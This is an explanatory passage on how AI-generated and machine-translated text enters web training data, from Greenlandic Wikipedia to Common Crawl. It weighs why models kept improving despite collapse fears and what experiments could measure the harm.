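Many small languages have little text on the web, so a few careless contributors can change much of it. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* published an investigation by Jacob Judah into machine-translated articles on Wikipedia. Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40 to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the articles in the Greenlandic edition, many of them using translation tools. The edition's administrator, Kenneth Wehr, deleted most of it and later asked for it to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

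For some of these languages, Wikipedia is among the largest sources of text online, and developers routinely use it to train translation systems and language models. A system trained on bad translations can therefore reproduce their mistakes, which contributors then publish in new articles. Wikipedia normally relies on readers to correct errors, but an edition with hardly any fluent editors lacks that check.

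The investigation shows that the poor translations existed and that developers train on Wikipedia. It doesn't measure how much worse any translation system became, which would require training the same system with and without the machine-translated articles. Estimates for the whole web are little help in judging this problem, because Visokay and colleagues had to use a single sensitivity figure for all languages other than English, and their test data covered only some of those languages.

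### Why models kept improving

Frontier models continued to improve through 2026 while AI text spread across the web. This contradicts the collapse experiments less directly than it may seem, because the worst results came from loops that discarded old data, whereas developers can keep theirs. Based on Visokay and colleagues' estimates, about 6% of pages would contain AI text in a dataset that pooled equal amounts of every Common Crawl snapshot from January 2019 to August 2026. Removing repeated copies of old pages would raise that figure, but the dataset would still be mostly human-written.

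Filtering is another possible reason. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that careless use of synthetic data may cause collapse, while careful selection may reduce the risk or even improve the model. The experiments with rewritten text support this for text that developers generate themselves. They are weaker evidence about text that other people publish, since its origin is usually unknown.

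Developers have also changed post-training, which teaches a model to answer questions and carry out tasks and increasingly uses outside checks such as running code. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect pre-training but probably not post-training, which mostly uses newly generated data or feedback from a task environment. Models could therefore get better at mathematics and programming even if the web text they learn from gets worse. Larger models and more computation could also hide the effect of worse web text.

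Field data can't separate these explanations because many things changed at once. If a new model scores 7 points higher than the last one, AI text might have done no harm while better post-training added 7 points, or AI text might have lowered the score by 3 points while post-training raised it by 10. Public benchmarks also mostly test whether answers are correct, so a loss of variety or of rarely needed knowledge might not show up in the scores.

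Comparing models trained on old and new web text wouldn't show whether AI text harms them either, because the newer text also describes more recent events and covers different subjects. A better experiment would train two models on the same recent crawl, with the AI text removed for one of them and the amount of training text kept equal. But *SynthSentry* (2026) warns that we have to presume any large crawl is contaminated to an unknown degree, and detectors can remove only part of the AI text. With the error rates that Visokay and colleagues found for English, deleting every flagged page would reduce the AI share from about 33% to 12%. The experiment would then compare models trained on more and less AI text, and a small difference in scores could mean either that AI text does little harm or that too much of it remained in both datasets.
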